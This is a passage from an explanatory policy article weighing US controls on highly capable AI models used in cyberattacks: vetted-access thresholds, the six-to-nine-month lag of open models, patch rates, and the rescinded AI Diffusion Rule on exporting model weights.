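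Even 12% could be worthwhile if defenders lose little. The threshold in the example of the 200 firms was 40% because the ban also took the frameworks away from defenders. If vetted access let every defender keep the model, any reduction in attacks would be an improvement. Real programmes leave some defenders out, so their threshold lies between zero and 40%.

Controls on the most capable models mainly delay access to their capabilities until open models catch up. The Stimson Center cites researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models are six to nine months behind the leading closed ones. Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April 2026, so on that estimate an open equivalent would arrive between October 2026 and January 2027.

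The delay is useful if defenders use it to repair their systems. If patches were ready on the first day and organisations fixed half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 97 days, the pace in Cyentia's study, about 27% would still be vulnerable after six months and 14% after nine. The Stimson Center doubts that defenders will use the time so well, because software maintainers already struggle to keep up with reports of flaws and the administration has proposed cutting $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency's budget.

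### Export rules on model weights

A government could try to control a model's weights (its parameters) instead of access to the model. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule extended US export controls to model weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown describes the outcome as a policy of not enforcing the rule. Either way, the Department of Commerce had no ready-made category for advanced models when it wanted to stop Fable a year later.

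The old rule controlled the export of model weights, so it would not have covered ordinary use of Fable, because customers never receive the weights. It would also have done little about American open-weight models, because the export rules exclude published software and technology, including freely released weights. It was better suited to cases where a company sends the weights of a closed model abroad.

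Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could publish a new control, using a temporary category for emerging technology, once it has decided which technical features of a model worry it. Developers would then know the threshold in advance instead of learning about it from a private letter. But a Chinese developer could still release a model above the threshold for anyone to download. On the day Fable's controls ended, Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit, said it was unclear how the government would handle Chinese models in the American market that were equally dangerous and had fewer safeguards.
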